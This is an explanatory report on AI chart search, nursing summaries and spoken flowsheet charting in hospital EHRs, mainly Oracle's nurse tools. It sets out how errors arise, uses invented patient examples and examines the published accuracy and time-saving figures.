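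The potassium request is among the safest uses of voice search for a nurse because it involves one type of value, the database stores that value in a defined field, and she can check the result against the laboratory page in seconds. A question about past operations, which Pennic also gives as an example, is riskier because the answer may be scattered across years of notes. If the software lists only three of a patient's four operations, the nurse will see no sign on the screen that one is missing.

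## How nursing summaries are written

A nursing summary is a short overview of a patient's state and care that the software drafts from the chart. Unlike the answer to a chart search, it also has to cover things the nurse did not know to ask about. Because the information comes from the chart, someone who has not read the chart cannot easily tell what is missing.

### What nurses need from a summary

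A summary can reduce the chart reading a nurse does at the start of a shift if it covers what has changed, what is due soon and what could go wrong. Ambience Healthcare, which sells a rival product, claims in *Building with Nurses for Nurses* that nurses routinely spend up to an hour piecing this information together, but it gives no data.

At handoff, a summary can also remind the outgoing nurse of things she might forget to mention. Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, list 27 items that nurses at their Australian institution should cover in a handoff. Some, such as the diagnosis and pending tests, would appear in any doctor's summary. Many others are mainly nursing matters, including the risk of falls and pressure injuries, intravenous lines, fluid balance, skin, diet, and how the patient gets to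 the toilet. A summary that works well for a doctor could therefore leave out information a nurse needs.

Nurses seem to want this kind of overview. In *AI‐powered nursing handoffs*, Vald, Sermet and colleagues (2025) surveyed nurses at the University of Iowa's health system about a template for AI-written handoff reports. The nurses found most of its parts useful but doubted that AI would fill them in accurately. Only 108 of the 2,118 nurses invited took part, so the results may mostly reflect the views of those interested in the subject.

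### What Oracle's summary draws on

According to Pennic, Oracle's nursing summaries combine notes from the different professions caring for the patient, doctors' orders, active medications and recent trends in laboratory results. The software condenses these into an overview for the shift.

The list does not mention flowsheets, which hold most of what nurses record. If the list is complete, Oracle's summary would cover the medical items on Conway's checklist much better than the nursing ones. Pennic may have shortened the list, since a nursing summary without vital signs would be odd. A hospital could check by entering a distinctive flowsheet value for a test patient and seeing whether it appears in the summary.

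"Active medications" is also ambiguous. A list of active medications normally shows what the patient is supposed to receive, but the next nurse also needs to know whether the previous nurse gave or withheld the six o'clock dose, which is in the medication administration record.

### An invented patient

Mr. Keller, an invented patient, is 74 and had bowel surgery two days ago. The table shows part of his chart at the 7 p.m. handoff.

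| Time | Place in the chart | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 8:10 am | Surgeon's note | Second day after bowel surgery. Taking clear liquids. |
| 11:30 am | Laboratory result | Haemoglobin 9.8 g/dL (11.2 yesterday) |
| 2:20 pm | Comment in a flowsheet | Dizzy on standing, nearly fell. Needs two people to help him up. |
| 4:45 pm | Diet order | Nothing by mouth |
| 5:00 pm | Doctor's note | Abdomen more swollen. Surgeon will reassess tonight. |

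The software might produce this summary:

> Mr. Keller, 74, had bowel surgery two days ago and is taking clear liquids. His haemoglobin has fallen from 11.2 to 9.8 g/dL since yesterday. His abdomen is more swollen, and the surgeon will reassess him tonight.

It reads well and every fact in it comes from the chart, but it still lists clear liquids, which a doctor stopped at 4:45 pm. If the night nurse gives Mr. Keller a drink and the surgeon then decides to operate, the team may have to delay the operation or accept a higher risk that he inhales his stomach contents under anaesthesia.

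The summary also omits his near fall, so the night nurse might take him to the bathroom without help, and he could fall on a fresh abdominal wound. The omission also hides a possible sign of internal bleeding, which can cause both dizziness and a falling haemoglobin. A nurse who knew about both would have more reason to check his blood pressure and call the surgeon straight away.

### How errors get into the draft

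The two main errors in drafted text are omission, which leaves out something that matters, and fabrication, which states something the record does not support. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, uses a third category, contradiction, where the chart and the summary both cover an item but disagree. The error about Mr. Keller's clear liquids fits this category better than the other two, since the record did support clear liquids that morning.

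Oracle has not published how its software drafts a summary. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best public description of a comparable system for nurses. The team connected Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to the nursing software of three hospitals in Taiwan and published the instructions, or prompts, used to write each section of the handoff document.

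The software first selects which parts of a long chart to include. The Taiwanese system uses a time limit for most sections. It includes laboratory results and surgical records from the past 48 hours, imaging reports from the past 24 hours, and bacterial cultures from the past six days. These limits keep the document short, but an operation drops out of the surgical section on the third day, though the background section may still mention it. In Mr. Keller's case, software that did not read flowsheet comments would miss the near fall.

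Selection can also produce a false statement. If the Taiwanese system has no imaging findings from the past day, the model is instructed to write "No radiology reports available." A nurse could take this to mean that the patient has had no scan, even if he had one two days earlier.

Late charting can put events in the wrong order. Suppose Mr. Keller's nurse recorded at 6:30 pm that he drank a cup of broth at 2 pm. Software that sorted entries by when they were typed would place the broth after the order to stop food and drink, and the summary might wrongly show that he could drink again. Software could also lose information by keeping only the latest value of each test. A haemoglobin of 9.8 means something different if it was 11.2 yesterday than if it has been 9.8 for a month.

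The Taiwanese prompts specify chronological order for laboratory results but newest-first order for blood glucose readings. A nurse who glances only at the top line of each list would see the oldest laboratory result but the latest glucose reading.

The surgeon's note and the diet order conflict on whether Mr. Keller may drink. Here the software should follow the newer entry, but that rule can fail. Doctors often copy text from yesterday's note into today's, which gives old facts a new date. If a new note contains "no known allergies" but an older list records a reaction to penicillin, software that always preferred the newest entry would omit the allergy. It is safer to show both entries and let the nurse find out which is right.

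A patient's chart sometimes contradicts the patient's current condition. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) reports that existing handoff tools generally work from a single stream of information, such as the electronic record. If the chart shows a patient on two litres of oxygen but he took off the mask ten minutes ago, these tools cannot detect the change. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital paperwork, reports that early users of AI summaries for hospital inpatients asked for checks against the patient's current state.

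The model then turns the selected records into prose. In shortening them, it may drop a detail that seems minor in the text but matters for the patient's care. It may also add information that isn't in the records. In early tests of the Taiwanese system, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. Chen's team told the model to use only the data provided and required nurses to check the result, but still considered the remaining risk unacceptable. The software now copies vital signs directly from the record instead of having the model write them.

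That is a sensible solution for numbers, which a database can display without rewriting, but it does not help with prose. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) introduces a test for a subtler error, in which a model removes the doubt from a diagnosis. For example, "possible pneumonia" in a doctor's note could become "pneumonia" in the handoff summary, and the next nurse would have no reason to expect the plan to change.

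The Taiwanese system's prompts prohibit the model from making inferences, but the prompt for the recommendations section requires priority interventions, monitoring needs and preventive measures. The model has to infer any of these that are missing from the chart.

**Linking statements to sources.** Some software lets the nurse trace a statement back to the chart. Mayo Clinic built a tool for its nurses that includes a patient summary with direct links. For example, a link beside "taking clear liquids" would open a surgeon's note from 8:10 am, and a night nurse who saw the time might suspect the statement was out of date.

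Software can also check its own draft. *AgenticSum* (2026) describes a system that shortens the source text, writes a draft, flags passages with weak support in the source, and rewrites only those. This helps against fabrication but much less against omission, because the check starts from the sentences in the draft, and a missing fact has no sentence to flag. Links have the same limitation. Nothing in Mr. Keller's summary would lead a nurse to the comment about his near fall.

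In Taiwan, a nurse reads the draft, makes any changes and clicks a button to confirm it. It matters which nurse does this. The outgoing nurse has been with the patient for hours and can notice if the draft leaves out a near fall. The incoming nurse may never have met the patient. If she generates the summary herself at the start of her shift, she can check it only against the chart, which the summary was supposed to save her from reading.

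### Studies with nurses

The Taiwanese study is by far the largest test with nurses. From October to December 2024, the system drafted about 327,000 handoff documents, each for one patient on one shift. Nurses edited 73% of them before confirming them. The share edited ranged from 51% to 86% depending on the hospital, shift and month.

These figures are not error rates, because one nurse may have corrected a wrong drug while another added that the patient's daughter would visit at eight, and an unedited draft may contain an error that the nurse missed. Chen and colleagues did not classify the edits or measure the accuracy of the drafts. One of the hospitals, Shuang Ho, has exactly the same number of edited documents in October and November on all three shifts, although the total number of documents changed, probably because somebody copied one month's figures into the other. Without that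 hospital, the overall share is 72%, so the likely mistake makes little difference.

The hospital company HCA Healthcare has tested Nurse Handoff, a tool it developed with Google. According to Google's *Can AI save nurses millions of hours of paperwork?*, nurses at one hospital rated it "86% factual and 90% helpful". Google does not explain the first figure. If it means that 14% of the statements were wrong, a summary with ten statements would contain one or two errors on average, which would be alarming at a handoff. If it means that 14% of the summaries contained an error, the result would be much better. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA and Google built a nurse-approved AI tool*, the tool was then in a pilot at five hospitals and displayed the patient's record beside the AI report. Nurses still have to check the statements, but this display makes that easier.

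Neither study shows how often a drafted nursing summary leaves out something important. To measure that, nurses would have to read the full charts, list what the next shift needed to know and compare the list with the drafts. This takes a lot of work, which may be why researchers have done it more often with doctors' documents, which hospitals started drafting with AI earlier.

### Studies with doctors and therapists

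*Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025) is the closest of these to a nursing handoff. In early 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote summaries for 50 patients moving from a New York emergency department to a ward. Emergency clinicians gave the summaries a median score of 4 out of 5 for quality and usefulness, and raised safety concerns about three (6%). They noted missing medications and laboratory results, and sometimes disagreed with how the model described a patient's stability. The clinicians who received the patients, and had to rely on the summaries, did not rate them.

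*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts of doctors' discharge notes. The audit found six omissions and one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors then used the draft containing the fabrication to write their notes. Five removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced left it in.

TechTarget covered a study in which doctors reported inaccuracies in 20% of AI-written discharge summaries and fabrications in 2%. The summaries often left out information, such as plans for stable chronic conditions and doubts about the diagnosis, but the doctors judged that 88% had no potential for harm. A doctor may reasonably consider stable diabetes a minor omission, but a night-shift nurse needs that information to know whether she has to check the patient's blood sugar.

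*Beyond accuracy and time saved* collects further results on errors. Reviewers checked 356 notes that software had drafted from recorded conversations and found omissions in 18% and fabrications in 11.5%. About 5% of the notes contained an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. In a much smaller sample, nine of eleven rehabilitation discharge summaries had at least one error that a therapist needed to check.

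Omissions were more common than fabrications in the studies that counted both. The rates vary widely, partly because some researchers count sentences and others count whole documents. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* includes results from Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians label 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found fabrications in 1.47% of the sentences and considered 44% of those serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

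If 1.47% of sentences contained a fabrication and errors were independent, about 26% of 20-sentence summaries would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853^20). For a nurse with five patients, the chance of at least one fabrication across the five summaries would be about 77%. Real errors probably cluster in difficult charts, which would lower both figures, and Asgari's team studied notes, not nursing summaries. The calculation mainly shows why a hospital should ask whether a vendor's error rate is per sentence or per patient.

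Quality scores need similar care, because a draft can score well for being organised and concise and still contain an invented detail, such as a splint. Researchers often judge drafts with PDQI-9, a scale designed for notes that people write. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduces an adapted version because the original does not address the particular problems of AI summaries.

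Several of these systems used models from 2024, and current models probably fabricate less. Omissions may be harder to eliminate. A better model can more accurately identify what matters in the text it receives, but it cannot include a flowsheet comment that the software never passed to it.

### How people's handoffs compare

Doctors also leave things out of their notes. In the audit of discharge notes, the researchers checked notes that six doctors had written by hand for the six items missing from the AI drafts. The doctors had left out the same item in 21 of 36 cases (58%). The researchers suggest that these items were not critical to safety, which is plausible. But they did not look for items that the doctors forgot and the software included, so the comparison cannot show which of them omitted more overall.

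*How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports another comparison, in which NYU Langone Health tested an AI tool on 100 patients admitted to general medicine. Senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries than in those by physicians, yet junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written ones. People tend to trust polished text, so light editing is poor evidence that a draft is accurate.

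Interruptions and lack of time also affect what nurses pass on in spoken handoffs, and much of it is vague. Conway and colleagues had two nurses label uncertain wording in 203 artificial handoff conversations. Their guide gives examples such as "I think ENT reviewed him", where the speaker is unsure, and "Bloods to be checked later", where nobody is assigned the task. The two nurses agreed only slightly more often than chance on which phrases were uncertain. If experienced nurses disagree about this on paper, a tired nurse can easily miss a vague phrase during a handoff.

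Hospitals have tried to make handoffs more reliable with fixed formats. A common one is SBAR, which divides the information into situation, background, assessment and recommendation. Conway's team describes the evidence for SBAR as low-certainty, so a summary in that format might not make the handoff safer.

In a spoken handoff, a nurse can say "I think" to show that something needs checking, whereas a model drafting a summary may turn a doubtful entry into a confident sentence. The listener can also ask questions and hear things that nobody entered in the chart. Mr. Keller's day nurse might well forget his exact haemoglobin, but she would probably remember catching him as he fell. A summary is more likely to help as a reminder for the outgoing nurse, who still talks through each patient, than as a replacement for the conversation.

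## Turning speech into chart entries

In August 2026 Oracle gave doctors a dictation function, which puts what they say into their documentation as text. Spoken charting, which most likely went on sale with the rest of the nurse version, must also break a nurse's sentence into discrete data and put each value in the right row at the right time.

### One sentence, five values

In this invented example, a nurse measures a patient's vital signs at 4:00 pm and gives him pain medicine at 4:10. Another patient then needs her, so she charts the measurements at 4:40. She says: "At four his blood pressure was 138 over 82, pulse 88, urine 250 and pain seven out of ten." The software should produce these entries:

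| Flowsheet row | Value | Unit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure, cuff | 138 | mmHg | 4:00 pm |
| Diastolic blood pressure, cuff | 82 | mmHg | 4:00 pm |
| Heart rate | 88 | beats per minute | 4:00 pm |
| Urine output, catheter | 250 | mL | 4:00 pm |
| Pain score | 7 | 0 to 10 scale | 4:00 pm |

The nurse mentioned four measurements, but EHRs usually store blood pressure as two numbers. She also left out the units, the cuff and the catheter, because any colleague would know what she meant. The software has to work these out.

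Oracle has not published its method. The most detailed public description of a comparable system is *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (2025), by Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues at Microsoft. It describes a research system, and Microsoft's commercial assistant for clinicians, Dragon Copilot, may work differently.

After speech recognition, which can introduce its own errors, a language model splits the transcript into segments that each contain one clinical fact. In the example, "pulse 88" would be one segment and "urine 250" another.

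The software then looks for the row that fits each segment. A hospital's flowsheets can have thousands of rows, more than most language models could process at once when Corbeil's team ran its tests. So the system compares the segment's meaning with every row's and passes only the closest matches to the model. Hwang and Kwak (2026), in *Team MKC at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, use a shortlist of ten rows and add a plain-language explanation of each. On their development data, showing the model these rows as well as worked examples raised the score from 74% to 83%.

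Next, the model extracts the value in a form the row allows. This is simple for a pulse, but most rows are not numeric. Of the 193 items in the test that Hwang and Kwak took part in, 20 take a number and 142 take choices from a list. For example, if the nurse says a patient "opens his eyes when I talk to him", the software has to find the matching level on a scale of consciousness.

Ordinary code can check the model's output. In *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, Karim and Uzuner (2026) use code to discard entries for rows that don't exist and to restrict choices to those on the row's list. If the model fills the same row twice, the code keeps only the first value. This could save the wrong value when a nurse corrects herself. For example, if she says "pulse 88, sorry, 98" and the model extracts both numbers in that order, the code keeps 88.

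A range check flags values that are impossible or very unlikely. Hwang and Kwak found temperatures of 37.5 °C that appeared as "375" in the test's data, which a range check would catch. It would not catch a pulse of 88 entered as 98, because both values are plausible.

Finally, the software has to attach a time, show the nurse a draft and file the entries once she approves them. The draft should show each row's full name, the time and the value. If it shows only "Output: 250 mL", the nurse cannot tell whether the software chose the right row.

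### Oracle's app for nurses

In an accessibility report from May 2025, more than a year before the release, Oracle (2025) described an early version of its nursing software as a mobile app that lets nurses chart discrete data by voice, including data they collect on rounds. The sample command is "chart that the patient has a pain level of 7 out of 10".

After most commands, the app displays the information and reads a summary aloud. If something is missing or ambiguous, the nurse can add or clarify it by tapping the screen or speaking. In the invented example, the app might prompt the nurse to specify whether the 250 mL came from a catheter.

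The report also gives evidence of an approval step, which Pennic does not mention in the article on the release. Oracle states that users can review, correct and confirm data "before they are finalized". This is an answer on a standard accessibility form, so it does not show whether a nurse confirms each value separately or accepts a whole list with one tap. Oracle may also have changed the app since the report.

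According to the same report, some text in the app's forms and lists did not get larger when the user chose a larger text size on an iPhone or iPad. A nurse who needs larger text might struggle to tell similar row names apart, which could make checking harder.

Oracle's sample command is also easy to interpret. It contains a single value, names the measurement and includes the word "chart", so the software does not have to infer whether the nurse wants to record something. A nurse who has just examined a patient would probably prefer to dictate all the findings at once.

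### Wrong row, wrong time

Suppose a patient has both a urinary catheter and a surgical drain, and the nurse empties 250 mL of urine but says only "emptied 250." The software might file the number under the drain. The chart would then show 250 mL of fluid from the wound and no urine, so a doctor might suspect both internal bleeding and failing kidneys. A range check would not catch the error, since 250 mL is possible for either.

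Splitting the sentence can cause time errors. The nurse said "at four" only once, at the beginning, so if the software processes each segment separately, it may file the blood pressure under 4:00 and everything else under 4:40, when she was speaking.

The pain score of seven would then appear half an hour after the pain medicine instead of ten minutes before it. The medicine would seem not to have worked, and a doctor might order a stronger dose. Software can reduce this risk by giving the model the whole sentence along with each segment, but the nurse still needs to see the times in the draft.

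### Why this is harder than drafting a note

A note about the same patient could just say that his blood pressure was 138 over 82. To enter that reading in a flowsheet, the software must also choose between rows that may have almost the same name. A hospital might have separate rows for blood pressure measured lying, sitting, standing and through a tube in an artery, and for pain at rest and pain on movement.

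These rows differ between hospitals, so a system that works well at one may need a lot of preparation at another. Corbeil's team used a separate list of rows for each of three hospitals, along with examples of how nurses there described their findings. Adding the examples raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 88.5% to 92.4%. A hospital that renames or removes rows would have to update the list.

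Normal findings are another difficulty. One of the Microsoft team's prompts includes the sentence "All other body systems within defined limits", which it treats as a single general finding. In a hospital where nurses must confirm every row, that sentence could represent dozens of entries, and the software would have to determine whether the nurse had checked each one.

A wrong value can also set off an alert before anyone reads it, because many hospitals use software to calculate warning scores from vital signs. A low blood pressure in the wrong patient's chart could send a team to the wrong bed. A normal reading taken at 4:00 but filed under 4:40 could hide that nobody has checked the patient since 4:00.

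When a note contains an odd statement, a doctor can often work out what the writer meant from the surrounding text. A number in a flowsheet cell has no surrounding text, although a sudden jump from the previous value may look suspicious.

### How ambient capture differs

Epic's tool for nurses, Chart with Art, uses ambient capture, so it works from ordinary talk at the bedside instead of dictation.

 

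*Mount Sinai Medical Center Extends Epic's Ambient AI to Inpatient Nursing* (Pennic, 2026) reports that this Miami Beach hospital was the fourth health system in the country to give Epic's tool to ward nurses. The tool works in English and Spanish and turns bedside conversations into draft nursing notes and care plans. A nurse must approve each draft before it enters the record, and patients can decline the recording. It is unclear whether the tool also fills in flowsheet rows. Abridge, best known for drafting doctors' notes, also offers nurses drafts based on bedside conversations.

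Ambient capture requires less work from the nurse, but it can record only what somebody says aloud. A nurse who checks a patient's back for pressure sores and finds none may say nothing. To get the finding into the chart, she has to say something like "the skin on your lower back looks healthy" or enter it afterwards. She may also not want to voice some observations in front of the patient, such as a suspicion that he has been drinking.

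The software also has to select which parts of a conversation belong in the chart. If the patient says "my pressure was 180 last week", the software should not record 180 as today's blood pressure. If his wife says her own pain is an eight, that should not become his pain score. Spoken charting largely avoids these problems because the nurse chooses what to record and when to speak.

Vendors use the word "ambient" loosely. Ambience Healthcare calls its function Ambient Flowsheet Documentation, but says it captures "the narrated patient assessment". The nurse therefore has to describe her findings aloud, which is closer to dictation than to conversation. Ambience also feeds the recorded assessments into its chart search and handoff reports, so a wrong entry could reappear in both.

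Aiva Health, another vendor, also describes its product as ambient. *What 2 Million Flowsheet Rows Tell Us About Ambient Documentation for Nurses*, by the company's director of clinical informatics (Visker, 2026), gives an example in which a nurse reports on the "patient in room 407". The nurse describes the patient's pain and the warm compress she applied for it, then how much the patient ate and urinated. Nobody would say all this in a normal conversation with a patient. Identifying the patient by room number is also risky if patients have recently changed rooms.

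The table compares these products with Microsoft's research system.

| Software | What the nurse says | What the software produces | What the nurse reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's nurse version | Findings she dictates on purpose | Discrete data | The data before they become final, according to Oracle's 2025 report |
| Aiva | Findings she dictates on purpose | Flowsheet entries | Unclear |
| Ambience | An assessment she narrates aloud | Flowsheet entries | Unclear |
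| Epic's Chart with Art | Ordinary talk at the bedside | Draft notes and care plans | Each draft before it enters the record |
| Microsoft's research system | Remarks she dictates on her rounds | Flowsheet entries | Nothing, since the tests covered only the software |

### How accurate the entries are

Oracle has not published an accuracy figure for spoken charting. The best results from real hospital flowsheets come from Corbeil's team, which tested its system on 149 dictations from three hospitals. Nurses had identified 1,788 observations in them, an average of 12 per dictation. GPT-4.1 had the highest average score, 92.4%.

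This is an F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of the software's entries that are correct, and recall (R), the share of the correct entries that the software finds. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), so software that adds many incorrect entries or misses many correct ones gets a low score.

An F1 score of 92% still leaves a lot to correct. Acute care nurses enter 631 to 875 values by hand in a shift. If a nurse spoke all of them and about 8% needed fixing, she would have to make roughly 50 to 70 corrections. The estimate is rough because F1 is not a simple error rate and newer models may do better. Even so, the time a nurse spends checking drafts matters as much as the time she saves on typing.

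Corbeil's team found two common kinds of error. The models had trouble matching a nurse's description to the right level on a medical scale and inferring an identifier that the nurse had left out, such as which IV the nurse means by "the IV looks fine" when the patient has two.

MEDIQA-SYNUR, a research challenge that Microsoft staff organised in early 2026, tested the same task using simulated dictations and reference answers by expert nurses. *Overview of the MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026 Shared Task* (Michalopoulos, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen teams took part. Karim and Uzuner scored 80.4% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Hwang and Kwak scored 79.6% with GPT-5.1.

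These scores understate the software's accuracy. Some row numbers were "03" in the reference answers but "3" in the software's output, and the scoring program counted these as errors. Such mismatches account for 147 of the 485 observations that Karim and Uzuner's system appeared to miss. If the system got all 147 right, its score would be about 86%.

Two of the Microsoft team's expert annotators labelled the same sample of artificial dictations and agreed on 86.8% of the labels. Some of the software's entries that were scored as errors may therefore be ones that another nurse would have accepted.

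When Karim and Uzuner's system chose the right row, it usually got the value right too. Most errors were missing entries or entries in rows that the reference answers did not use. For instance, the system filled in "secondary diagnosis" 61 times, but the reference answers used that row only three times.

Nurses checking a draft therefore have to compare the numbers and also remember everything they said, so that they notice if something is missing. This is harder after a long dictation. Karim and Uzuner found more errors in dictations that contained more observations, while the length of the text mattered less. That is partly because each extra observation is another chance to make a mistake, but it is still a reason to dictate a few values at a time.

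Having the model check its own work hardly helped. Karim and Uzuner gave GPT-5.2 its first draft and the original transcript, and told it to remove unsupported entries and add missing ones. The score rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The challenge's scoring program compared only the row and the value of each entry, not the time, so software that put every observation under the wrong hour could still have received a perfect score. The results also include no speech recognition errors, because the dictations were text from the start.

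Visker reports that staff at several health systems have used Aiva's software to document two million flowsheet rows by voice. That is the largest count among the sources, but the article gives no accuracy figure. At 631 to 875 entries per shift, two million rows equals all the manual entries from about 2,300 to 3,200 nursing shifts. A hospital with 100 nurses on each of two daily shifts would make that many entries in roughly two weeks.

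According to the article, common uses include fluid intake and output, hourly safety checks, and entries about lines and drains, all of which nurses often do away from a computer. Nurses also dictate comments, which suggests they want to record more than the defined fields allow. Nursing assistants hold down a button for short entries, while therapists dictate longer accounts that the software divides among the relevant rows.

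Visker also mentions recording when nurses stop intravenous drips for patients under observation, because these times affect what the hospital gets paid. The time is the value being recorded in such an entry, so a hospital would need its own test of whether the software records it correctly.

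## How much time such tools save

Nobody has published a measurement of how much time the nurse version of Oracle's agent saves. The only time figure in Pennic's article on the release is the 400,000 hours that Oracle says the agent has saved doctors. The best available evidence comes from Oracle's results for doctors and from studies of other companies' tools, a few of which involved nurses.

### Oracle's figures for doctors

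Oracle has announced several savings since 2024. All those in the table concern the function that drafts doctors' notes from conversations.

| Announced | Saving | Whose time | Stated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 41% of documentation time, or 66 minutes a day | AtlantiCare's outpatient clinicians | Two-month comparison of the agent with PowerChart |
| March 2025 | Nearly 30% of daily documentation time | Doctors using the agent | None |
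| February 2026 | About 40% of documentation time per patient | Doctors using the agent | None |
| April 2026 | 18.6% of time per patient | Clinicians in 18 outpatient specialties at Southwest General, Ohio | October to December 2024 compared with the same months of 2025 |
| August 2026 | More than 400,000 hours in total | Doctors in the United States | None |

The total that Oracle announced in August 2026 is the hardest of these figures to interpret. Mboizi (2026) points out in *Oracle Expands Health Clinical AI Agent With Coding and Chart Review* that Oracle did not disclose how it calculated the hours or whether anyone had verified them. In February, Oracle attributed an earlier total of 200,000 hours to reports from customers, so the August total may be a sum of hospitals' own estimates.

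Another way to get such a total is to multiply the number of notes by an assumed saving per note. At five minutes per note, 400,000 hours would require 4.8 million notes. If the true saving was two minutes, the same notes would have saved only 160,000 hours. The total also grows as more doctors start using the agent, even if each saves little.

In March 2025 Oracle reported a fall of nearly 30% in documentation time per day, while Oracle (2026), announcing the British launch, gave a fall of about 40% per patient. Oracle probably measured different doctors or different periods. For both figures to be true of the same doctors over the same period, the doctors would have had to use some of the saved time to see roughly a sixth more patients each day.

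Oracle (2024) describes in one sentence how it measured AtlantiCare's 41% reduction in documentation time. It compared documentation time "across a two-month period" with the agent and with PowerChart, the charting software in its older EHR, but does not specify whether the same doctors used both. The saving of 66 minutes a day implies that doctors had been spending about 161 minutes a day on documentation. A later Oracle announcement shows that the result came from outpatient care.

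Jordan Ruch, AtlantiCare's chief information officer, later told Becker's Hospital Review that the agent cut documentation time by 40 to 50%, or about five minutes per patient, in a comparison of the same clinicians before and after they started using it. At that rate, a clinician would need to use it for 13 patients to save 66 minutes. But the 260 clinicians using it produced close to 1,000 notes a day, or about four each, which would save each clinician about 19 minutes a day. Some clinicians were off work on any given day, so those on duty saved more than that, but the typical saving was probably still well below 66 minutes.

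Southwest General's result is the smallest and has the clearest method. Oracle (2026) compared the same three months in two successive years, which avoids seasonal differences. But it describes the 18.6% saving as time in the EHR in the main text and as documentation time in the footnote. Oracle also reports a 14.15% fall in after-hours work, defined as work between 6 pm and 6 am. This definition would not suit nurses, because it would count eleven hours of an ordinary night shift as after-hours work.

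Oracle does not mention a control group for any of these results.

### AtlantiCare's emergency departments

Oracle has published one result for nurses, from a project that changed much more than their software. Oracle helped AtlantiCare reorganise its emergency departments and introduce AI agents and ED LaunchPoint, a screen that gives emergency staff an overview of their patients. The project's results compare September to November 2025 with February to April 2026.

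| Staff | Measure, per patient | Before | After | Fall reported by Oracle | Fall calculated from the times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Documentation time | 5 min 36 s | 3 min 18 s | 37% | 41% |
| Nurses | Active time in the EHR | 7 min 53 s | 7 min 36 s | 6% | 3.6% |

Oracle's percentages do not match its times. The footnotes repeat both without explaining the difference, which is too large to come from rounding. A 37% fall would have cut the doctors' time to 3 minutes 32 seconds, and a 6% fall would have cut the nurses' time to 7 minutes 25 seconds. Oracle may have averaged each person's percentage change, which can differ from the change in the overall average, or some of the numbers may be wrong.

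The recalculated 41% for doctors equals AtlantiCare's outpatient result from 2024, but the two come from different departments and periods, so one does not confirm the other.

The times show that nurses save 17 seconds per patient. A nurse who cared for 15 emergency patients in a shift would save about four minutes, or seven if Oracle's 6% figure is correct.

AI may have had little to do with the 17-second saving. The measurements ended more than four months before the nurse version went on sale, and Oracle does not describe any AI function that the nurses used. The project raised the share of their chart review done in a newer set of screens from 29% to 70%. Those screens could explain the saving, as could clearer notes from doctors or a different mix of patients in spring than in autumn.

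The data come from the Lights On Network, Oracle's system for analysing how staff use its EHR. Oracle gives no margin of error for the nurses' result, so the change could be ordinary variation.

### A study with a control group

In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, one of the largest studies of AI note drafting, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues followed 8,581 outpatient clinicians at five American academic health systems between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 1,809 got access to an AI scribe, which drafts notes from conversations with patients, and the rest did not. The scribes came from Abridge, Ambience and Microsoft's subsidiary Nuance, and all five health systems used Epic's EHR. Researchers at Mass General Brigham and the University of California, San Francisco led the study, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic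 Health Record Use*.

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences:

saving = change without the tool − change with the tool

If time falls by 20 minutes among clinicians with a scribe and by 5 minutes among those without one, the estimated saving is 15 minutes. The method assumes that, without scribes, both groups' times would have changed by the same amount. The researchers tested this by checking that the groups' times had moved roughly in parallel before anyone got a scribe.

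In the study, total EHR time fell by about 35 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments among clinicians who got a scribe. It also fell by about 10 minutes among the other clinicians, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the scribe's effect. After adjusting for individual differences, the month and the number of visits, the researchers estimated a saving of 13.4 minutes.

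Documentation time fell by 7 minutes among clinicians with scribes and rose by 7 minutes among the others. The adjusted saving was 16 minutes, so a simple before-and-after comparison of clinicians with scribes would have understated the saving. The unadjusted figures are rough, because the "after" period begins when the first clinician at each health system got a scribe, and many colleagues got theirs later.

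These savings equal about 3% of EHR time and 10% of documentation time, well below the 18.6 to 41% that Oracle reports for its note-drafting function. One reason is that Rotenstein's team counted everyone who had access to the scribe, including people who hardly used it. Only 32% used it in at least half of their visits. Those frequent users saved 27 minutes of documentation, about 16% of their earlier documentation time, which is still below Oracle's range.

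Documentation time fell slightly more than total EHR time, although it is part of that total. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other EHR work, such as checking earlier notes or answering patients' messages. EHR work outside scheduled hours did not fall significantly.

At four of the five health systems, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the adjustments missed. Rotenstein also sits on an AI advisory board at Augmedix, a scribe company whose product was not part of the study. But other research points to similarly modest savings. In a randomised trial that Rotenstein's team cites, documentation time fell by 9.5% with one product but not with another. Providence (2026) also reports a modest effect from Microsoft's Dragon Copilot in a large study at a community-based health system.

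### Studies with nurses

The studies with nurses are smaller, and none has a control group. In *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*, Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues studied 52 registered nurses at 14 German care homes in 2024 and 2025. The nurses dictated to voize, a phone app that turns speech into structured entries for them to approve, much as Oracle's spoken charting is supposed to do. Observers followed each nurse through a morning shift and timed every documentation task, then did the same about eight weeks after the home introduced the app.

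Average documentation time fell from 54 to 39 minutes per shift. After adjustment, the reduction was 15 minutes, or about 28% (95% confidence interval 8 to 22 minutes). Individual results ranged from 86 minutes less to 33 minutes more.

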